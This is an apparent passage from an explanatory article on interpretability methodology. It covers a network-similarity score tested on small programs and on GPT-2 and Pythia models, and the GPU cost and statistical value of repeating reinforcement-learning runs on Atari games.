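If A and B use the same algorithm, B should look like another variant of A, so $q$ is about a half and the score is near 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, $q$ is 1 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested the score on networks made from known programs. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting, and made 100 networks from each. Pairs of networks from the same program had high scores. Pairs from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs from a sorting program and a counting program averaged 0.01. The score therefore seems to reflect how similar two programs are, as well as whether they are the same.

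The researchers then tried it on two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. Earlier studies had found that the two families complete a certain kind of sentence differently. The average score was 0.13 for pairs of models from different families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 for pairs within each family. However, two Pythia models scored higher with one of the GPT-2 models, and the researchers aren't sure why.

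The method is promising for Q-networks but hasn't been tried on them. Sun and Toneva tested it only on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and none of their tests compared agents from repeated reinforcement learning runs. The method also requires knowing which parts of each network don't matter for the task. Earlier studies had already identified those parts in the language models, but a researcher with ten DQN agents would first have to identify them in each agent.

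### The cost of retraining

Training usually takes the most computing time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on one GPU, or roughly four days per run. At that rate, ten runs on one game would take about 40 GPU-days, and 30 runs about 120. Their own experiments used much shorter training, with each run taking three to five hours, so 30 runs would fit into about a week. Even so, their 18,200 runs took between 2,400 and 3,600 GPU-days in total.

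The first few extra runs raise the lower bound the most. Going from one run to five raises it by 50 percentage points, while going from ten to 30 takes five times as many extra runs and raises it by 16. A team with a limited budget could do more runs by using a smaller game or shorter training, but its claim would then be about that game or training length.

Researchers can sometimes use released agents without training any themselves. The Atari Model Zoo has at least three runs of each algorithm on each game. If a finding holds in all three, the lower bound on the share of runs in which it holds is 37 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Agarwal and colleagues released scores for all their runs, which help with the statistics but don't include networks to interpret.

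For language models, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) suggests using the Pythia and OLMo 2 collections, and points out that the models people release are not a representative sample of those they could have trained. Once many researchers have searched the same agents for ideas, those agents can no longer confirm the ideas independently, so it would help if publishers of shared collections held some runs back.

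Few teams could afford even a second training run for an agent as large as VPT. They could repeat only the reinforcement learning stage from the same pretrained weights, which would support claims about that stage. Jucys and colleagues cite earlier work in which behaviour in unfamiliar situations varied even between runs that started from the same pretrained weights. They also note that manual study won't keep up if an agent's inner workings change unpredictably with further training, and they call for techniques that run automatically after every significant update. A test fixed in advance, like the one for the Breakout tunnel, comes close to this because a program can apply it to each new version of the agent.
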